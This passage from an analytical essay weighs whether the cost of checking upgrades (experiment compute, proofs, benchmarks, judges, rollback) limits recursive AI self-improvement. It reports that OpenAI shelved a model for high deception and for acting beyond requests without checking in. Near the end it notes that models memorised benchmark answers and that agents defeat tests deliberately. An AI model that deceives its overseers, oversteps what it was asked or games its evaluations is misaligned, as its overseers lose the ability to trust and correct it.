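A tenfold increase in labour raises output to 1.8. With unlimited labour, the second term in the denominator vanishes but the first remains, so output only doubles. Output is capped in this way whenever $r$ is negative, but not when $r$ is zero or positive. At $r = 0$ the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, $C^aL^{1-a}$, and with equal weights, doubling output takes four times the labour.

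| $r$ | Elasticity $\sigma$ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.43 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No cap |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 | about 320 | No cap |

Across the rows, ten times the labour gives between 1.8 and 4.6 times the output, a spread that would be difficult to distinguish in noisy data. At a thousand times the labour, the range is from 2 to about 320 times the output.

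The case $r = -1$ is the same as Amdahl's law, the computer science rule for how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster. If researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking can only double their pace. If they spend a tenth of their time waiting, the limit is tenfold. The checking delay in the earlier examples therefore acts like $r = -1$, with $a$ equal to the share of time spent waiting at the start. But in the formula a company can raise the cap by buying more chips, while some waits can't be shortened that way.

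### When better software supplies more researchers

To find out whether growth explodes, a model also needs to describe how research output turns into better software. A common version is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = Y^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $A$ is the level of software. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ rises in proportion to $A$. If experiments cost nothing, $Y$ does too, and the growth rate is $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Growth then accelerates whenever $\lambda/\beta$, the returns to software research, is above 1.

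Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that the returns might well be above 1. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then added the initial speed-up from automating research, the distance to the limits of software, and a penalty for parallel labour. They estimated the returns at about 1.2, but thought anything from 0.4 to 3.6 was plausible. They gave a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period.

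Both papers relied heavily on estimates of returns for several kinds of software by researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. The estimate for the chess program Stockfish, one of the better-documented cases, was about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion even before accounting for the resources that experiments require.

Charging for experiments raises the threshold. In the Cobb-Douglas form, twice the labour increases output only by a factor of $2^{1-a}$, so growth on fixed chips accelerates only if

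$$(1-a)\frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of two thirds, so returns must be above 3 for progress to accelerate without more compute. It uses annual growth rates from AI labs of about 1.3 for research compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for software. The weighted inputs therefore grew at about 1.15, which puts returns just below 1. If compute stopped growing and only labour kept pace with software, effective returns would fall to about 0.3. On these numbers, progress would slow down after full automation unless the company also obtained more chips.

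A negative $r$ has a harsher effect in the long run, once labour is plentiful. $Y$ gets stuck at its cap while improvements keep getting harder, so growth eventually slows however high the initial returns were. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI making this argument. How far software could improve before that slowdown depends on $r$, and Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of it for AI research. It pointed instead to American manufacturing, where economists had put the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.7. With equal weights, that would cap research output at five times its starting level.

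Some recent models still leave experiments out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that let AI do more research per chip from those that let it take over tasks only people could do before. The paper acknowledges that its model does not describe when a shortage of experiment compute could prevent an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues do include experiment compute, separately from the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute that trains new models. They also count human labour and data as possible bottlenecks. Any of these bottlenecks could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research.

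### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of $\sigma$ for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assembled figures on compute, staff and wages at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, so the more easily a company could replace researchers with compute, the more it should have shifted towards compute.

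Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ at about 2.6 in their baseline model. At that value, compute and labour are good substitutes, and a shortage of compute would not prevent an explosion. In another model, where only the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models matters, they estimated $\sigma$ at about zero, so extra labour would add almost nothing without extra compute.

An invented case shows the reason for the difference. A company has 100 times as much compute as it had five years ago, but its largest model also takes 100 times as much compute to train. The company can do 100 times as many experiments if they are measured in calculations, but no more than before if they are measured in full-size training runs.

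So the disagreement is largely about how big a test has to be to validate an upgrade. Researchers can keep finding improvements with little compute if trials on small models reliably show whether a change will help a large one, but they will soon run short of compute if only nearly full-size runs can show it. Real research includes both kinds of change. Bugs usually show up at small scale, but the method that Anthropic's agents developed for supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An estimate of $\sigma$ for the whole field averages over both kinds, and the mix could shift towards large tests once AI has used up the ideas that small tests can settle.

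Whitfill and Wu say that limited data on research compute and wages restrict their analysis. Also, during the same decade, AI companies discovered that larger models worked better, and they would have bought far more compute for that reason even if its price had not changed. Some of the apparent substitution in the baseline estimate may be due to this discovery rather than to price changes. Whitfill and Wu want to run randomised trials, which would avoid this problem.

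Even a precise estimate might not hold for an intelligence explosion. Compute for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude since 2012, much faster than the number of researchers, whereas a software explosion would multiply labour while compute stayed fixed. The formula also gives strange results when applied far outside the range of its data. For example, if it were fitted to a laboratory that owned one pocket calculator, a strongly negative $r$ would imply that any number of modern chips could make its research only a few times faster.

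### Choosing better experiments

A natural reply to the compute objection is that better researchers choose better experiments and so need fewer. Raising $L$ in the formula adds more labour of the same kind, so a cap on what a million ordinary researchers could do with today's chips may not apply to researchers who are much better than anyone alive. Forethought gives weight to this reply, and its preferred $r$ is closer to zero than Epoch AI's manufacturing figure suggests.

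The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, built the reply into its AI Futures Model of December 2025. The model uses a formula like the one above to calculate how fast a company gets through experiments, given its coding labour and experiment compute. It then multiplies this rate by "research taste", which is how well researchers choose and interpret experiments. A shortage of compute limits the number of experiments but not taste. If a company can run five times as many experiments and better taste makes each one four times as valuable, research speeds up twentyfold.

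Some forecasts depend on very large gains in research taste. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assumed that superintelligence would multiply the pace of AI research by about 2,000. If the number of experiments could rise at most fivefold, each experiment would have to become 400 times as valuable. The forecast placed superintelligence in April 2028, with a range from June 2027 to beyond 2100. According to a disclaimer from December 2025, the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

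If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, a researcher with perfect taste, who never chose a bad experiment, would have ten times as many successes. Any further gain has to come from larger successes or from learning more per experiment. People acquire taste by seeing which ideas work. An AI can study far more past results than any person, but those results will be less helpful for a design unlike any earlier one.

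*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects to treating progress as a simple product of two factors, where a large gain in one makes up for a shortage of the other. AI research involves many different activities, and excellent judgement about experiments does not make up for a slow step elsewhere. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* tries an alternative to the standard equation, but acknowledges that a central quantity cannot yet be measured and has no historical parallel. Researchers' intuitions about that quantity differ widely.

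The abilities of AI systems in early 2026 fit the formula better than the reply. Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement when choosing goals. At that time AI was therefore adding more to the factor that compute can cap than to taste, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

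### Time and errors

In all these models, as in Yudkowsky's list of resources, experiments are a resource a company can have more or less of. The formula gives the same $C$ for a hundred experiments run in parallel as for a hundred run one after another, even though the second set takes far longer.

The exponent $\lambda$ discounts parallel work by making each extra unit of effort worth less, but it doesn't solve this problem because it never sets a minimum time for a round of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also don't include calendar time in their list of bottlenecks. Burtsev's model is an exception because it delays the benefit of each upgrade until a validated successor exists.

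The standard equation also leaves out faulty tests. Suppose that people propose 100 changes, of which ten are good, and that the company's test passes every good change and 5% of the rest. The company accepts ten good changes and four or five bad ones. An AI then proposes 1,000 changes, but its ideas are worse on average, and only ten are good. The company accepts those ten and about 50 bad ones. In the equation, labour has risen tenfold and output should rise with it, but the software may well have got worse. A modeller could account for more accurate tests by making each experiment use more compute. The harm from bad changes that pass would need a negative term, which the equation doesn't have.

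### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the fullest sceptical treatment of these growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that Chalmers and Bostrom did too little to support the growth their conclusions require. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that without it we should consider the claim very unlikely.

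One of his arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. *Summary* gives the examples of drug and agricultural research, where returns on spending have diminished rapidly. Even a small decline in returns becomes large when it compounds over many rounds. If each doubling of capability took 5% more effort than the last, the 101st would take about 130 times as much effort as the first.

A fixed team would be making almost no progress by then, but in an intelligence explosion the team also grows. If each doubling of capability also doubles the research labour that AI supplies, then after 100 doublings the labour has grown by a factor of $2^{100}$, while the difficulty has grown only 130-fold. Growth slows only if the effort per doubling more than doubles each time. Growth can therefore accelerate despite diminishing returns, and the argument depends on how steeply returns diminish.

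Computer chips, an example that both Thorstad's critics and his supporters use, show how mild diminishing returns can be. Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimated that keeping chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, which is a steep decline in productivity per researcher. But density doubled about 20 times over those decades, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion to density, growth would easily have accelerated. However, this calculation leaves out what chip companies spent on factories and test equipment, the same kind of omission that the newer models are meant to correct.

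Thorstad's other relevant argument is that a process can't run faster than its slowest part, so an explosion requires that no essential part stay slow. The summary's claim that a single bottleneck would halt an explosion is too strong. A bottleneck limits the pace, and if the limit is a thousand times today's pace, a great deal can still happen.

The two arguments are stronger together. A 5% rise in difficulty per doubling is negligible while extra labour can still make up for scarce experiments. Once a shortage of compute caps research output, extra labour no longer helps, and every doubling takes 5% longer than the last. In the Cobb-Douglas case with a weight of two thirds on compute, there is no cap, but twice the labour yields only 26% more output, so growth slows if difficulty rises by more than 26% per doubling. The compute that experiments require therefore determines how steeply returns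 must diminish for Thorstad to be right.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewed internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

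The estimate is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

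Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much effective labour must have grown if the pace of capability progress doubled. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if only software sped up, it must have improved about two to three times as fast as before. Improving software takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra combines the two in a Cobb-Douglas form with equal weights, so the increase in effective labour is the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and allowing for this raises her estimate to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain from using the company's internal models.

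Her calculation can be repeated with the other values of $r$. Suppose that software is improving 2.5 times as fast, that this reflects a 2.5-fold rise in research output, and that experiment compute has kept to its old trend. That would rule out an $r$ of −1 with equal weights, which allows at most a doubling of research output. With manufacturing's elasticity of 0.7, effective labour would need to have risen about twelvefold, which happens to match what the staff reported. But Cotra's version, which has no cap, fits nearly as well. METR's finding therefore counts against the tightest limits on research, but it doesn't show whether research will reach a looser limit, such as five times the old pace.

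The measurement includes checking, since it is based on finished models, which Anthropic released only after whatever testing it thought necessary. The pace doubled despite that checking. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to test. Progress could be slower on work that is harder to judge, and the benchmarks would not show it.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's judgement that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year. That analysis would be the most valuable part of the assessment for studying the cost of checking. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated research, and propose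 tracking other measures, such as the capital share of their research spending. A record of how long researchers wait for test results, before and after AI took over the coding, would be better evidence of the checking delay than any benchmark.

### Google DeepMind's account of its progress

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Faster releases are weak evidence about checking, because a company can release models more often by improving each one less or by testing it less.

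AI can also take over a lot of the work without speeding up progress much. Suppose AI writes nearly all of a company's code. If writing code had taken a fifth of the research cycle, doing it instantly would, by Amdahl's law, make the whole cycle only 25% faster, and a gain that small could be hard to see in an index of capability. The other four fifths might have been spent waiting for experiments, or just as plausibly on meetings and thinking. Counting the code changes that still need a person wouldn't show which, because the count would combine changes that a person reviews, partly writes, or specifies. It would also treat a change that takes a minute the same as one that starts a month-long experiment.

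Experts disagree about how to interpret companies' current use of AI in research. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe some who expect fully automated research and rapid acceleration, and others who see AI assistance as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Past forecasts are another kind of evidence, because anyone who expected testing to slow AI down should have predicted slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

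Todd's own forecasts were among those that were too low. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, by the same date, and models passed 50% a year early. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open math problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem the month before, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

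The record of forecasts is more mixed over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median forecasts for that year with the results. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low by about 13 points on a test of simple computer use and by 20 points on a cybersecurity test.

These results count against any broad claim that slow tests would keep AI to its earlier pace through 2026. They are much weaker evidence about the cost of checking, because the forecasters weren't predicting that cost, and progress can beat expectations if companies spend more or have better ideas, even when each test takes as long as ever. The largest surprises also came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large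 effects on the economy or employment by now. He also cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario with unusually fast progress. A modest delay from checking would produce a gap like this, but so would many other small errors in a forecast.

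## How cheap checking can become: proofs, tests and shortcuts

AI progress has sped up most clearly where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. If an AI could check its own upgrades as easily as a computer checks a sum, ignoring the effort of checking would barely weaken the classic arguments.

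### Proving that a rewrite helps

A proof would be the ideal check, because a proven upgrade needs no trial run. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a self-improving program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with a program for dealing with the outside world, which can be mediocre, and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment, the cost of each computation and its utility function. The utility function usually measures how much reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher produces candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

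$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

The right-hand side covers every better rewrite that the machine might find by waiting, so a proof of the target theorem shows that switching now is worth more than waiting. This is Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, and it follows almost directly from how he wrote the condition. It assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can prove useful.

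Unlike the classic growth arguments, this design accounts for the resources used in checking. The utility function counts the computation used in the proof search, and the target theorem specifies a time for the switch because checking and switching take time. The proof also partly checks the machine's goals, since the machine can replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better by the standards of the old one.

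Finding a proof can take enormously long. The initial searcher runs through short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of time that depends on its length. If there are $K$ possible instructions, and the right program has $l$ of them and runs for $f$ steps, the search takes roughly

$$f \times K^{l}$$

steps. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions that runs for a million steps would take $10^{26}$ steps to find. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about three years. If the program had 25 instructions, the search would take about 300,000 years.

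Schmidhuber notes that earlier methods with fixed searchers have slowdowns of far more than $10^{1000}$. A Gödel machine can escape such slowdowns by rewriting its searcher, but it has to find the first rewrite with the slow searcher it started with.

### A day to check the Riemann hypothesis

Today's AI systems don't have to search for proofs so blindly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish that many.

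Lean's users certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and reported that it worked. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved the right theorem, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

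Finding the proof had taken months of expert guidance. If an AI could state in Lean that an upgrade makes it more capable, and prove it, checking the proof might take a day or less, even if the proof was huge. Finding the proof would be the difficult part, but that is a kind of thinking and should speed up as the AI improves.

But the checkers had a precise statement to check against. The Riemann hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had carefully examined the wording. Nobody has a comparable statement of what "more capable" means. Someone would have to specify which tasks count, how to score them and how often the system will meet each one, and the proof would be only as good as those choices.

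The proof would then have to predict how the upgraded system behaves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider this impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. They give the example of adding tools to a coding agent, a language model equipped to write and run code. A testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another, even though more tools seem bound to help. Whether the tool confuses the agent depends on the model's training, which no axiom covers.

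Some upgrades are much easier to prove. A new sorting routine might provably give the same output as the old one in half as many steps. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, which is clearly worth the moment it takes to install. Proofs could therefore reduce the work of checking a speed explosion, at least until the easy speedups run out. They help much less with upgrades meant to improve the AI's conclusions.

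Schmidhuber accepted that his machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, but said that in such cases "humans cannot do much either". People can, however, run the new version and see how well it does. He was thinking of machines that may need a whole lifetime to find out how good a behaviour is, and so could test only one. Most upgrades to a coding agent show their effects much sooner.

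### Benchmarks in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine that Zhang and colleagues built replaces the proof with a test. It starts with a single coding agent and keeps an archive of every working agent descended from it. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
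3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Each new agent therefore cost about $275 and took roughly eight hours, since the system worked on two at a time.

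Zhang and colleagues saved money by testing in stages. On SWE-bench, each new agent attempted ten tasks, and those that could still edit code attempted 50 more. Only agents that solved over 40% and ranked in the top two went on to another 140. But for an agent that can solve 40% of such tasks, the standard error of its score is about six percentage points after 60 tasks and more than three after 200, so the tests would miss many small improvements.

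The archive makes up for some of this. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their own parents. A system that kept only proven improvements would have discarded them. Even a perfectly accurate test of present ability would reject some changes that are worth keeping because they help later.

The benchmark measures programming, but the loop is meant to make agents better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues argue that these are nearly the same skill, because an agent improves itself by writing code. Their results give this some support. Progress slowed early when the original agent made all the changes, but continued when improved agents made them. Srikanth and colleagues found no such advantage in their own test, but it was too noisy to rule one out.

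Only the code around the agents' language model changed, and testing new code takes hours. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for future work because of the computing power it needs. If every round required a newly trained model, each test would have to wait for the training to finish.

A change of model can also make old test results out of date. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the same code raised it only from 23.0% to 33.0%. An AI that upgrades its model may therefore have to recheck its earlier upgrades.

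### Replacing the test with a judgement

Later systems are designed to get more out of each test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. This is sensible because an agent that scores badly can have excellent descendants, but the system still has to test those descendants.

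*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) identifies testing each edit as the bottleneck in both time and money. Running a full benchmark is reliable but expensive, while a small sample of tasks is cheaper but gives noisier results. The paper's system, SIFT, uses a language model to judge which of two versions looks better, and the paper reports competitive gains in much less time. Such a judge can be biased, though. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) examined an AI reviewer that accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones.

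Predicting an edit's value from its text takes even less work. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tested 96 edits in each run and fitted a simple formula to the results. From then on, they used the formula to choose which of every eight new edits to test. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.18 to 0.34 with the measured scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

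These correlations are weak but still useful. If scores follow a bell curve and the predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with them, then picking the edit with the best prediction gives

$$\text{expected gain} = \rho \times \text{expected gain from picking the truly best edit}$$

where both gains are measured from the average edit. The formula would therefore capture between about a fifth and a third of the possible gain, almost for free. It might really do better than that, because the measured scores were themselves noisy.

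However, the formula has to be fitted to test results. Labelling the 96 edits took about two thirds of all the test attempts in a run on Polyglot, and more on the other benchmark. With the same total number of attempts, the final agents beat those from the Huxley-Gödel method by 0.1 to 2.7 points, which could be luck. The formula would also have to be fitted again if the agents changed a lot. If the upgrades were newly trained models, each label would require a training run.

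Iacob and colleagues let the judges improve along with the agents. Their system keeps one judge in place for a while so that scores stay comparable. Meanwhile, it tests rival judges on examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. A rival replaces the current judge only if it does better on these examples, and the system then erases every score that depended on the old judge. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, this produced an agent that solved 82.1% of the tasks held back for the final test, compared with 75.0% when the tests stayed fixed.

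This is good evidence that an AI can help improve its own tests, as Yudkowsky expected. It also shows why some of the tests must stay fixed, since the known answers keep the judges and agents from drifting into error together. Known answers are plentiful for programming and olympiad mathematics, but they will be scarce for abilities that no person or earlier AI has.

### Small trials for large systems

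The usual shortcut in AI research is to test a change in a cheap setting and assume that it will work in an expensive one. The speed-ups that Karpathy's agent found on a small model carried over to a larger one, but the method that Anthropic's agents developed for supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly. Iacob and colleagues got results between these two.

They ran their DeepSWE search with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set to low reasoning effort, which uses less computation per task. They then tried the finished code with the model set to higher effort.

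| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra with standard code | Code evolved with fixed tests | Code evolved with improving judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (used in the search) | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The best code was 13 points ahead at low effort but less than three points ahead at high effort. The code evolved with fixed tests lost its lead at high effort. Differences of a point or two may be chance, but it makes sense for the leads to shrink, because a stronger system may already do well what the new code helped a weaker one do. Someone who saw only the low-effort trial would have greatly overestimated the gain at high effort.

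A better trial can narrow this gap. In another experiment, agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. The search scored them on walking, but the final test was jumping. When the search added larger and larger obstacles to the walking task, all five runs led to a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them. The harder trial required only slightly more computation.

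But someone has to know which obstacles to add, and the only sure way to learn whether small trials predict large results is to run some large trials. For changes to how models are trained, *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a benchmark that reruns each proposed training method from scratch and scores it with a hidden, fixed test. This avoids guessing, but at the scale of a leading model it would require paying for a full training run.

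### How far parallel tests can go

With enough computers, an AI can attempt all the tasks in a benchmark at once, so the test takes only as long as the slowest task. Zhang and colleagues could have finished in much less than two weeks this way.

A test still takes at least as long as its slowest task, and that minimum rises as AI takes on longer work. If an AI works ten times as fast as a person, it finishes a task that takes a person 32 hours in a little over three hours. A project that takes a person 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes it more than eight days. More computers don't shorten that, although faster thinking does if the project involves no waiting. To find out whether a successor is better at year-long research, the AI may have to let it do some, or assume that performance on shorter tasks predicts performance on longer ones.

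Parallel testing also can't replace a sequence of upgrades. The Darwin Gödel Machine could have created and tested all 80 agents in about eight hours by running them at once, but each would then have been a direct modification of the first agent, and none could have built on another's improvements.

### Building on upgrades before the results are in

An AI could also avoid the wait by installing each upgrade immediately and returning to the earlier version if the upgrade turns out to be bad. Schmidhuber used this kind of method before the Gödel machine. His success-story algorithm lets a learner change itself and later undoes any changes that did not lead to faster gains in reward.

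How much time this saves depends on how often upgrades work. Let $q$ be the chance that an upgrade is good, $d$ the time to design it and $v$ the time until its test results arrive. An AI that waits for each result needs $(d+v)/q$ on average for every upgrade it keeps. An AI that carries on while it waits, and discards everything built on a bad upgrade, needs

$$\frac{d+v}{q} - v$$

It therefore saves exactly one testing period per successful upgrade. The table assumes one day of design and 30 days of testing.

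| Chance that an upgrade is good | Days per kept upgrade if the AI waits | Days if it carries on and rolls back |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 31 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 34 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 62 | 32 |
| 7% | 443 | 413 |

Rollback removes almost all the delay for a designer that is nearly always right, but hardly helps one that is usually wrong. The success rate in the last row is close to that of Srikanth and colleagues' agent, which had seven of its 99 rewrites accepted. A designer with that success rate would do better to test many alternatives at once. With 50 candidates, it would have a 97% chance of at least one good upgrade, and could find it after a single wait.

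As thinking speeds up and $d$ shrinks towards zero, the time per upgrade in the rollback case approaches $v(1-q)/q$. With a 90% success rate and a 30-day test, that is a little over three days, so growth still ends up exponential. It can reach infinity in finite time only if mistakes also become rarer fast enough, for example if the odds of a bad upgrade halve every round. A more intelligent designer might manage this for familiar kinds of change, but it seems harder for the leaps to new designs that a fast takeoff may need.

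The calculation also assumes that the AI can undo a bad upgrade and all its effects. Restoring old code is easy, but the AI can't take back an email it sent or recover the computing power it wasted. A bad upgrade might also damage the AI's ability to notice that something is wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided this danger because its agents could not modify the program that kept the archive and chose the parents.

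### Skipping checks in a race

Some systems already change themselves without running a benchmark test each time. Live-SWE-Agent, another system in the survey of agentic systems, rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. If a new tool fails, the agent often detects the failure within minutes because the task goes badly. This is reasonable for small changes that the agent can easily drop, but much riskier for changes to its underlying model.

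A developer in a race might skip larger checks too. Suppose 90% of upgrades help and the other 10% do equal harm. If the developer accepts them all, the average gain per attempted upgrade is 80% of the gain from a good one. A perfect check that removes the bad ones raises this to 90%. Skipping the check is then faster if the check would lengthen each cycle by more than an eighth. But if only half of the upgrades help, a developer that skips the check makes no progress on average, and if fewer than half help, its system gets worse. Competition therefore gives a developer a reason to skip the check only when its upgrades are already very reliable.

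A developer in a race has more reason to skip the goal check, but OpenAI has accepted a delay for such a check. In September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them first.

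The model's competence does not seem to have been the problem. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), it was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, on GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier the same month. The delay came from alignment tests, so it is not evidence that validating upgrades is slow.

Cancelling a model's release doesn't necessarily slow self-improvement, since a company can still use the model in its own research. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company wanted its models to be safe for internal use as well as for customers. If that means keeping unsafe models out of research, a failed check of a model's goals would delay the next round of self-improvement as well as the release.

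### When the tests are wrong

All of these methods except proof depend on tests that measure the right thing. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's best-known result, turned out to have serious faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions.

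The faulty problems therefore made up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct solution that differed from the expected one, a programmer who solved every problem in a different way would score at most 84%. The best models had just risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. When scores are this close to the limit, a developer can no longer easily tell whether a new model has stopped improving or the test has stopped measuring the improvement.

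Some of the successes were doubtful too, because leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, according to The Decoder. The benchmark could therefore reject a good upgrade because its solutions were unusual and accept a useless one because it had memorized more answers.

OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified to remove faults like these. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* had already identified tests that were too specific or unrelated to the problem. Careful human review reduced these errors, but many remained, and they mattered more once models could solve most of the sound problems.

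The faults probably don't overturn the Darwin Gödel Machine's result. The first and last agents faced the same tests and used the same model, and the last agent's score of 50% is far below the ceiling. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, although the search had never used that benchmark. A second, independent test protects well against faults in the first, but it adds to the cost of checking.

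More capable agents can also defeat a test deliberately, and some have gone looking for information about how an evaluation scores them.

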